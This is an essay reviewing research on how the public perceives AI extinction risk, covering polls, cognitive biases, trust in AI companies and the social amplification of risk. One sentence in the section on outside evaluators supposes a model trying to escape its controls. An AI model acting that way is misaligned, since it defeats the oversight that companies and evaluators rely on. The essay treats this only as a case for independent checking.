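Everyone is in that position with an AI catastrophe, and the nearest substitutes are films. In 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list three things that might cause human extinction within 100 years. About 9% mentioned AI and 58% mentioned climate change. A year earlier, the polling company YouGov had shown Britons a list of threats and let them pick up to three. About 17% picked AI and 38% picked climate change. So without a list, fewer people named AI and more named climate change. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but leave it out because it might look silly.

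### When numbers stop mattering

People show *scope insensitivity* when their feelings or choices don't keep up with the size of what is at stake. *Frozen by stress* describes an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich in which people would donate about as much to save one panda as to save four when the presentation engaged their emotions. Similarly, according to *Compassion Fade* (2014), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found that people value saving a human life less when it is part of a larger tragedy. A brain study, *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (2026), reports weaker responses when more people are in danger.

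A curve that flattens as deaths increase can describe such numbing. Suppose, for illustration, the strength of feeling grows with the square root of the number of deaths, $v(n) = \sqrt{n}$. A disaster that kills 8 billion people then feels only 10 times as bad as one that kills 80 million, although it kills 100 times as many. The real curve may have a different shape.

Strong feelings can also lead people to ignore how likely an outcome is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls *probability neglect*. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* cites another experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, in which people reacted to emotionally charged outcomes in almost the same way whether the chance was 1% or 99%. Someone terrified of AI might therefore take little comfort from learning that the risk is a tenth of what they had thought.

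The table below compares what these four tendencies predict, using expected deaths as the yardstick, although that choice is open to dispute.

| | Too much fear of AI catastrophe | Too little fear of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Affect heuristic | People dislike AI for other reasons, such as job losses | People enjoy using chatbots |
| Availability | A film or a recent incident is fresh in their minds | They can't think of any example |
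| Scope insensitivity | A small accident upsets them as much as a large one would | Billions of deaths feel little worse than millions |
| Probability neglect | The idea terrifies them and the chance is tiny | The idea terrifies them, but a large chance worries them no more than a tiny one |

Every row has an entry in both columns, so a researcher could use these tendencies to explain almost any poll result after the fact. To test them, the researcher would have to measure what people feel and remember about AI before asking them how dangerous they think it is.

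### Everyone, or almost everyone

A disaster that kills everyone differs from one with survivors because nobody is left to rebuild. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested how much this matters to people, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Schubert and colleagues describe people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

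Other groups answered altered versions of the question. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile without killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
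| It kills people, and humanity will have a very long and happy future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

Numbing cannot explain why most people chose the first 80% of deaths as the worse loss. In a world of 8 billion, those deaths number 6.4 billion, and killing the survivors adds 1.6 billion. Someone who counts every living person equally should say that the first loss is four times as bad. To judge the second loss worse, a person has to count the future that would disappear with the last survivors.

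Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and neglect the long term. In support of this, reminding participants to consider the long term roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder also hints that the long term should count. Even with it, half of the British group and most of the American group did not find extinction uniquely bad. Some of them may have thought about the future and decided that people who never exist lose nothing.

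The researchers also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, and 24 of the 28 who answered the basic version found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. Such a person could agree with an ordinary voter about the probability of an AI catastrophe and still think preventing it is far more urgent.

### A likely extinction that few voters rank as a top issue

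The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, before the public warnings of that September. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

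| Percentage of all voters | Named AI as a top issue | Did not name AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Did not think so | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because of rounding, the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%. Even so, expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made little difference to whether voters treated it as a top issue. Most of those who named AI did not think extinction likely, so they probably had other problems in mind. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that Americans link AI to the cost of living, and that 79% worry that the government has no plan for the displacement of whole industries.

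*Issue salience* is how high people rank an issue among the problems that concern them, so an issue can worry voters a good deal and still come tenth. Other long-term dangers also rank low. When Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people in June to name the most important political issue in their own words, 32% gave answers about the economy and 1% about the climate. AI's salience may be rising. In a poll reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance than any other.

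### Do voters mean it?

Many of the 27% may not firmly believe that AI will end humanity. Respondents face no consequences for calling extinction "likely" in a survey, and they may use the answer to express a general dislike of AI.

People give such answers more readily when they don't have to rank the risk against other problems. The best evidence comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which studied extinction from any cause. In a sample of 185 Americans, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. When 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

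People also change their probability estimates easily. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the chance of an event by its consequences. These participants gave a median chance of extinction this century of 5%, compared with 12% among those who had no lesson. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the median estimate for AI rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a discussion at the Harvard event. A belief that can change this much in one evening may have little effect on how someone ranks political issues.

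Offhand answers probably don't explain the whole gap, because even people who give lower estimates of the risk set a very high threshold for prioritizing it. In one of Coleman and colleagues' studies, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but the median chance at which they thought prevention should become the top priority was 30%. In a Chinese sample, the medians were 15% and 40%.

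Coleman and colleagues also tried to lower the chance of extinction at which people would make preventing it the top priority. They had some of 1,000 Americans first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. The median chance required fell from 20% to 9.5%, but the priority participants gave extinction relative to issues such as healthcare and education stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, though their own data give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the untreated group in this experiment averaged +0.54. Two months later, the untreated group in the experiment with the lesson averaged −0.68.

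### Distance, worry and helplessness

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks AI's dangers will remain theoretical for voters until those dangers affect their own lives. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This is a good reason to expect opinion on jobs to shift quickly. It is a weaker guide to opinion on extinction, because nobody could vote after experiencing it, although a smaller disaster might make extinction seem closer.

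People may also be able to worry about only so much at once. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 96% of young Americans were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, petrol or utilities, and 40% were extremely concerned. But a question about top issues cannot show that such worries make people worry less about AI. Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues from 16 options, so they had to leave out 14, however much they worried about them.

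Another possible explanation is that people feel helpless. Coleman and colleagues found little sign that people think governments are powerless. In their survey, 92.4% thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. When respondents rated how much various actors could do if they wanted to, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments averaged 5.78 and ordinary citizens 3.04. Feeling personally powerless might explain why people don't campaign about AI, but it doesn't explain well why they don't want the government to put AI first, unless they think the government could act but won't.

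### A sensible ranking

Voters might also have good reasons for their answers. A policy's benefit depends on how much it reduces a danger, as well as on the size of the danger. If a policy reduces the chance of a catastrophe by $\Delta p$, and the catastrophe would cause $c$ deaths, the policy prevents $\Delta p \times c$ expected deaths. A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 30% but thinks that no law would change it would expect such a law to prevent no deaths, and so should prefer better hospitals.

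However, the reduction doesn't have to be large. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 800,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Someone who reasons this way can rank AI low only by assuming that policy would achieve almost nothing. Coleman and colleagues did not measure how large a reduction people thought possible. Voters also don't have to count expected deaths. They may think they owe more to people who are suffering now, or take a "top issue" to mean one that should decide their vote, which AI can't do if the candidates hardly differ on it.

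The explanation that survey answers don't commit people to anything has the most direct support so far, and the explanation that people feel helpless about governments has the least. A survey that followed the same voters over time could distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | What to do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap answers | Ask again two weeks later, and ask for a percentage | Many drop the belief, and those who keep it rank AI much higher |
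| Distance | Ask when they expect extinction and how strongly they feel about it | Among firm believers, those who expect it soon or dread it rank AI higher |
| Limited worry | Have a random half think about rent and food prices first, then rate each worry separately | That half worries less about AI |
| Helplessness | Ask whether any government action would work, then show a random half evidence that one would | Doubters who see the evidence rank AI higher |
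| Sensible ranking | Ask how much good government action could do on each issue | Rankings follow these answers more closely than the perceived size of each danger |

Helplessness and a sensible ranking are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because a voter who thinks nothing will reduce the risk from AI has a good reason to rank it low. To separate the two, researchers can look for voters who think the government could greatly reduce that risk but could do even more good in healthcare. These voters do not feel helpless, and their ranking makes sense given what they believe.

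## Trust and political identity

Whether voters think a government could reduce the risk from AI depends partly on whether they trust the people who would do it. Trust also affects how they see the risk itself. Hardly anyone can examine an advanced AI model, so most people rely on those who build, test or regulate these models. Researchers have studied the same kind of reliance for nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food, and they disagree about how much it explains people's views of risk.

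### Shared values and past performance

In *Trust in Risk Management*, Earle (2010) distinguishes *trust*, which is reliance based on a relationship, from *confidence*, which is reliance based on the other party's past behavior or on rules that limit what it can do in the future. In the model Earle developed with the psychologist Michael Siegrist, people trust someone mainly because they believe that person shares their values. A patient may have confidence in a surgeon with an excellent record but not trust the surgeon's advice to operate, because surgeons earn money from operations.

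Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested the two separately. They had 152 London students estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser was much more accurate than the other. A short text also told the students whether each adviser agreed with them on five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". For the first 16 activities, the students saw the true figure after each estimate. For the next 16 they did not, and the researchers measured how far each estimate leaned towards the better adviser:

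$$\text{revealed trust} = \frac{|J - W|}{|J - W| + |J - B|}$$

Here $J$ is the student's estimate, $B$ is the better adviser's advice and $W$ is the worse adviser's. If the better adviser suggests 10 deaths per million, the worse one suggests 20 and the student answers 14, the score is 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6. A score of 0.5 means the student favoured neither adviser.

The average was 0.61 when the government agency was the better adviser and 0.58 when the consumer organisation was. Students also relied more on an adviser who shared their values, and did so about equally whether or not that adviser was accurate. Someone's opinion about money is no guide to how well they know the death rate from scuba diving, so shared values could easily have misled the students.

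The students could learn who was accurate because they saw the true figures. Nobody can learn who is accurate about an AI catastrophe this way, because none has happened. Forecasters can build a track record on nearer-term questions, such as when a model will pass a certain test, but someone good at those may still be wrong about extinction. With so little evidence of who is accurate, listeners may instead trust speakers who seem to be their kind of person.

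### Whether trust matters more when people know less

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that people use trust to fill gaps in their knowledge. Cyclists know from experience how dangerous cycling is and have little need for an official's opinion, but few people can judge a pesticide for themselves. The researchers had 91 people rate 25 hazards. For hazards people knew little about, greater trust in the authorities correlated strongly with seeing less risk and more benefit, while for hazards they knew a lot about, there was no significant correlation. If this account is right, trust should matter a great deal for AI, because most people know little about it.

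The result did not replicate in a much larger study. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people, mostly students and American online workers, about 33 hazards. People who trusted the authorities again saw less risk, but the link was slightly stronger when they felt they knew a lot (a standardised coefficient of −0.18) than when they felt they knew little (−0.15). The difference is so small that trust mattered about equally in both cases. The original finding may have been a fluke of a small sample, or the internet may have changed how people use experts.

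Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, report something closer to the older result. They had 1,256 people use more and less human-like versions of an AI financial adviser. Among people who knew little about finance, those who found the adviser more human-like trusted its competence more and saw less risk in following its advice. Among people who knew a lot, a human-like adviser made the advice seem riskier. The study measured trust in a tool, though, and a person can trust a chatbot's advice while distrusting the company that sells it.

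Pauer and colleagues also looked at personal control, in an analysis they had not planned in detail beforehand. Trust was a little more important when people felt they had less control than they wanted. This pattern appeared only for hazards people often met in their own lives, so it may not apply to an AI catastrophe, which nobody has experienced, even if people feel they lack control over AI. AI was also not among the 33 hazards studied. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, say the link between trust and perceived risk depends on how morally important people find an issue. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. These findings don't justify assuming that trust dominates people's views of AI just because AI is hard to understand.

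### Losing trust and gaining it

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Slovic and colleagues gave people 45 statements about the running of a nuclear power plant and asked how each would change their trust in its managers. Eiser and White (2006) reanalysed the responses in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* and found that, on a scale from −7 to +7, the bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 and the good news raised it by 3.07. Slovic noted that bad news tends to be a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, whereas good news is often just the absence of one, such as a day of safe operation, which newspapers don't report.

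But many people disliked nuclear power before they saw the statements. Someone who already thinks the industry is dishonest will readily believe in a cover-up and doubt a clean safety record. When Eiser and White attributed the same events to the pharmaceutical industry, which their participants viewed more favourably, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about GM food and found that those with clear views for or against it interpreted news about it to fit those views. Bad news had more effect than good news on people in the middle, so Slovic's asymmetry seems to be real for the undecided. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who initially distrusted an industry still trusted it less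 than others did after hearing good news about it.

The kind of news also affects how much trust changes. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) compared single events at a nuclear plant with standing policies. The table shows how much each, in a small follow-up study, raised or lowered trust. The largest possible change was 3.

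| | Good news raised trust by | Bad news lowered trust by |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Policy | 1.69 | 1.68 |

The asymmetry disappeared for policies, probably because people can use a policy to predict many future cases. This suggests that an AI company would gain little reputation from announcing one successful safety test, but that a rule binding it in every release might help its reputation as much as a bad rule would hurt it.

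Even a disaster may change opinion less than one would expect. Eiser and colleagues surveyed people who lived near a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and surveyed them again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

### Attitudes that shape trust

People's attitudes to a technology may produce the trust that researchers use to explain those attitudes. In the usual account, trust in a regulator leads people to see little risk and therefore accept the technology. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared this with an alternative in which people first like or dislike the technology and then answer every question to match, including the one about the regulator. The alternative better fitted three sets of British survey data on GM food. General feelings about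 GM food accounted for much of the overlap between trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance. This extends the affect heuristic to trust, since people who say they distrust the regulator can be expressing a dislike of GM food.

As Siegrist notes, surveys taken at one moment are poor evidence about causes, and this weakens both accounts. Pauer and colleagues cite a study in which people's trust five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident predicted how they responded to it. Trust came first in that case, but an older attitude to nuclear power could have shaped both. The experiment by Twyman and colleagues gives better evidence that trust can be a cause, because the researchers decided which adviser would share the student's values. But few students can have had strong feelings about the death rate in mining. Trust probably shapes opinion more when a subject is new or dull,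 and attitudes probably shape trust more once people have taken sides. AI seems to be changing from a new subject into one on which people have taken sides.

### When the company gives the warning

Managers of nuclear plants usually say their plants are safe, so people who distrust them worry more. Leaders of AI companies have instead said that their own technology might kill everyone, which makes the effect of distrust hard to predict. People who doubt a company's competence will worry more about what it is building, while those who doubt its honesty may dismiss the warning and worry less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but that figure alone doesn't show whether those people believe the warnings.

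People's existing attitudes may affect which risk messages they trust. Eiser and White describe experiments on food colouring in which people trusted a message that it was harmful more than a message that it was safe, but only if they already viewed the colouring negatively. If the same is true of AI, people who dislike it will trust a company that warns about it more than one that reassures them.

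### The charge that doom sells

Many critics say that warnings of extinction are advertising. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, points out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market flotations that could value them at about a trillion dollars. Investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and warning that AI could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful, and therefore easily capable of routine office work. Serazio allows that the risks may be real and that the people who describe them may not be trying to sell anything.

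This makes the charge much harder to answer than an accusation of lying. Even if every executive sincerely believes what they say, investors still choose which executives get billions of dollars, and they may favour those who expect AI to transform or destroy the world over those who expect it to be a useful office tool. If they do, the industry would be full of sincere people whose beliefs suit its finances.

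The science writer Philip Ball thinks the industry has gained authority as well as money. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that journalists then assume the builders know best. But someone can be excellent at training models and have no special insight into how institutions would react to them.

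Others suspect that AI companies warn of catastrophe to win favourable regulation. A licence that costs millions of dollars to obtain may put a small company out of business but only inconveniences a large one. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, critics saw an attempt to keep out competitors. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said later that year that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models.

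The evidence for this is mixed. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models while sparing small ones. The bill would not have helped a company that only wanted to burden its smaller rivals, and a company that wanted rules of its own choosing might well have opposed it. OpenAI's opposition also fits the advertising charge, since a company can profit from talk of danger and still resist any law that addresses it.

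### What a resignation can show

Defenders of the warnings reply that people rarely say things that damage their own interests unless they believe them. A company that says its product might kill everyone invites regulation and frightens customers. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, and an unpopular industry has an obvious reason not to mention extinction. However, a warning that alienates voters may still attract investors, so whether it hurts the company depends on who hears it.

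Resignations are better evidence, because the person who resigns gives something up. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Leaving the job is stronger evidence than that denial, since someone performing a stunt would also deny it.

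A rough calculation shows why. Suppose you think it equally likely that an AI insider does or does not believe in the danger. Once the insider has warned the public, the chance that they believe it is

$$P(\text{believes} \mid \text{warns}) = \frac{P(\text{warns} \mid \text{believes})}{P(\text{warns} \mid \text{believes}) + P(\text{warns} \mid \text{doesn't believe})}$$

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a chief executive is 50% likely to believe in the danger. If 60% of those who believed in it would warn about it, and 50% of those who didn't would do so anyway because it attracts money, a warning raises the chance that the executive believes in it only to 55%. Now suppose that an employee is also 50% likely to believe in the danger, and that 2% of employees who did would resign over it in public, but only 0.1% of those who didn't. A public resignation then raises the chance that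 the employee believes in it to 95%. If critics are right that companies' warnings are marketing, those warnings are almost no evidence of danger, but that doesn't make the danger any less likely.

The 95% is the chance that the person is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. News coverage is also selective, because nobody reports on the researchers who stay in their jobs and think the risk is small. But not everyone who stays thinks the risk is small. Evan Hubinger supported Coxon's warning while working at Anthropic, and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

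The dates also count against Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story of extinction. *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the danger, which Ball mentions, came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. The industry did not invent the idea, though it may have spread it and profited from it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders check some of what they say. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish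 independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Such evaluators could give the public a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on trusting the companies' motives. If a company says that a model tried to escape its controls, an evaluator with access to the records can check whether it did. That would help answer the charge that warnings are marketing when the warning is about a past event. It would help much less with forecasts, because a company's records can't establish the probability of extinction.

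How much the evaluators change public trust will depend on their powers. Of the good news in Slovic's study, a local board with the authority to close the plant raised trust most. Evaluators who can publish but cannot stop a release have less power than that. They may also grow too close to the people they watch. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks, and a 2009 internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks. The discovery that a company had hidden something from its evaluators could severely damage trust, since falsified records and cover-ups were among the items that lowered trust most in Slovic's study.

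People who distrust the industry would probably discount a favourable report, as distrustful participants did in the study by Cvetkovich and colleagues. Most people have never heard of METR. The reports may first influence legislators and journalists, who have more reason to read them.

### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, goes further than Poortinga and Pidgeon and explains people's attitudes to many hazards by their loyalty to a group. In his theory of *cultural cognition*, people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit the values of those around them. This can serve them well, because one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate but can lose them friends. Kahan places people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Egalitarian communitarians tend to be suspicious of industry and quick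 to see its dangers, while hierarchical individualists tend to resent restrictions on business and doubt the dangers that would justify them.

Group values also affect whom people regard as an expert. In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed Americans an invented scientist with excellent credentials. When the scientist wrote that climate change was a serious danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians considered the scientist a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. In another study, Kahan and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed most about climate change when their members were good with numbers and science, so more education might not bring them together.

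James Druckman and Mary McGrath object that such results don't prove that people are protecting their group. Someone who has honestly concluded that climate change is harmless has some reason to doubt a scientist who says otherwise, just as most people would doubt a doctor who recommended smoking. The experiment would give the same result in either case. Sjöberg objects that the older value scales from which Kahan's work developed explained at most about a tenth of the differences in perceived risk. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist who has criticised the theory at length, has found with colleagues that telling Americans how many climate scientists agree shifts the views of conservatives as well as liberals. Kahan doubts that such messages work outside an experiment, where people also hear from their own side's politicians and commentators.

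### A new gap between liberals and conservatives

AI offers a test of these ideas, because Americans had not divided over it along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the share of Americans who are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity:

| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

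Liberals went from slightly less concerned than conservatives to much more concerned. A separate poll that month, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found a similar gap between the parties on AI's risks in general. In that poll, 53% of Democrats thought these risks very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans.

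Values alone can't explain the change, because liberals already had egalitarian values in 2023, when they were no more worried than anyone else. Kahan could reply that people first have to learn which side their group is on. That may be what happened, but unless the theory can be used to predict when a hazard will take on a political meaning, it could fit any trend.

Trust may be a simpler explanation. Joe Biden was president during the 2023 poll and Donald Trump during the 2026 poll. Liberals who distrust the Trump administration may expect it to manage AI badly, and so see more danger in the same technology. If so, the gap should shrink or reverse when a Democrat next becomes president, whereas a gap based on lasting values should remain. Liberals may also have come to dislike AI for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs, and that dislike may influence how they judge the risk of extinction.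 Two polls three years apart can't distinguish between these explanations.

As liberals became more worried, the share of conservatives who were concerned moved by only one point and was still above 40%. That share should have fallen if the warnings had come to look like a liberal cause that conservatives felt obliged to reject.

### Choosing who speaks

The research supports choosing a messenger according to what the audience doubts. An AI company's researchers know its models best, but people who suspect marketing will trust them less because of their employer's interests. A former employee can more credibly claim to be sincere, provided they disclose any shares they still hold. If the audience doubts the speaker's competence, an evaluator who has tested the model would be a better choice than either, at least for describing what the model has done.

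When Eiser and White asked Britons whom they trusted about the risks of mobile phones and contaminated land, scientists and doctors scored well, while business and government scored badly. Friends and family also scored well, even though respondents to the mobile phone survey thought they themselves knew more about the subject than their peers. An expert who briefs local doctors or clergy may therefore reach people who would ignore the same expert on television.

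Political identity makes it risky to rely on one kind of messenger. If only liberal politicians talk about extinction, conservatives may conclude that it is a liberal cause. A conservative who takes the danger seriously can probably reach them more easily, and the YouGov figures suggest that many conservatives do. Two speakers who disagree about almost everything else would be better still, because listeners could not easily attribute their agreement to a shared interest.

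A messenger whose values people trust can still mislead them, as the less accurate adviser could in the experiment by Twyman and colleagues. Communicators who choose such a messenger should make sure the messenger knows the evidence, because the audience may not check.

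## How society amplifies or mutes a warning

Most people hear a warning about AI only after a journalist has shortened it, and a politician may already have dismissed it. The *social amplification of risk framework* (SARF) describes what happens to a warning on its way to the public and what people then do about it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed the framework to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern and enormous costs.

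One of their examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation that escaped will probably kill nobody. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter rules, reduced reactor operation worldwide and increased opposition to nuclear power. Someone who had estimated only the expected deaths would have missed nearly all of these effects.

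### From an event to its ripples

The process begins with an event, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of pollution. Most people don't experience the event themselves, so they depend on signals, which are the pieces of information that reach them about it. Kasperson and colleagues took this idea from communications theory, in which everyone who passes on a message strengthens some parts of it and weakens others.

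*Amplification stations* are the people and groups who pass on signals about a risk, including scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and circles of friends. People at each station filter the signals, because nobody can attend to all of them. They interpret the rest, often with shortcuts such as the affect heuristic, and judge them by their own values. They also compare their views with those of people around them before deciding whether to tolerate the risk or act on it.

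Four features of information about a hazard affect how strongly people respond. A large volume of coverage can increase concern even if every story is accurate, because it keeps attention on one danger. Disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic reports also have an effect, such as those during the Three Mile Island accident that said a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days. Finally, words can carry associations, such as that of "nuclear" with mushroom clouds.

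People's reactions to an event also depend on what they think it reveals about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its *signal value*. A train crash that kills many people may cause little public alarm, because people understand trains and know they sometimes crash. A small accident in a genetics laboratory can cause much more alarm if people conclude that nobody has the work under control. Kasperson and colleagues give the resignation of company officials on grounds of conscience as one example of an event with high signal value, and suggest that the public will take it to mean that managers are hiding the risks.

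The public response has further effects, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples in a pond. Governments may pass new rules, and customers may stop buying a product. A place or technology can acquire a *stigma*, a reputation so bad that people avoid it. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first. But worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25%, regardless of the producer.

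Ripples can change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues say these are among the riskiest things a plant does. Ripples can also reach unrelated technologies. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes British workshops where participants distrusted assurances about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, partly because officials had told them that fracking for gas was safe.

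### A danger that stayed quiet

Society can also weaken a signal, which SARF researchers call *attenuation*. In the American opioid crisis, signs of danger grew for years before 2011 while the public response stayed muted, according to a study by Cantor and colleagues described in the 2022 review. Addiction spread until it became a national health emergency. People died one at a time and in different towns, often after taking prescribed drugs, so journalists had no single event to report. After 2011, media attention grew and people began to look for someone to hold responsible.

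Cantor and colleagues found that SARF helped them organize this history but gave too little weight to money. A company that earns billions from a painkiller has a reason to keep signals about addiction weak. Anyone who applies SARF to AI should therefore ask who profits when a warning spreads or fades.

Attenuation can be useful, because people meet far more risks than they could worry about and get through the day by ignoring most of them. It becomes harmful when they ignore a danger they could have reduced.

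### What the tests have found

Under SARF, public concern should rise and fall with media coverage. Frewer, Miles and Marsh tested this when unpublished research findings prompted widespread reporting on the risks of GM food. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* reports that people saw more risk and less benefit in GM food while coverage was rising. When coverage fell, perceived risk seemed to fall too, but perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year, so measuring only perceived risk would have missed the lasting effect.

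In an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, messages became shorter and less accurate as they passed along a chain of ten people. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave the first person in each chain balanced information. The more times the message was passed on, the more negative statements it contained, especially when people dreaded the topic. Showing people the original information again did not correct this. A balanced account of extinction risk may therefore become less balanced each time someone repeats it, even if nobody means to mislead.

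One danger can also draw attention away from others. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, analysed 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021. They identified 14 events that stood out from ordinary risk news and found that coverage of COVID-19 reduced coverage of other risks.

These studies support parts of SARF, but what readers believe can differ from what journalists print. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 review that researchers have measured coverage more than its effect on perceptions. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sponsored a study of risk reporting in the first half of 1999. The researchers found that people combined what they read with personal experience and other sources (HSE, *Social amplification of risk*, 2001). On social media, the same posts can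 raise concern in one audience and lower it in another.

### Amplified compared with what?

The word "amplified" suggests that a warning started at a correct level. Rayner's *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity* (1988) was published as a commentary alongside the original paper, and the 2022 review summarises the objection that SARF treats the experts' assessment as correct and society as distorting it. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* raises the related problem that it is often unclear whether "amplification" refers to disproportionate media coverage of a risk or to the risk itself.

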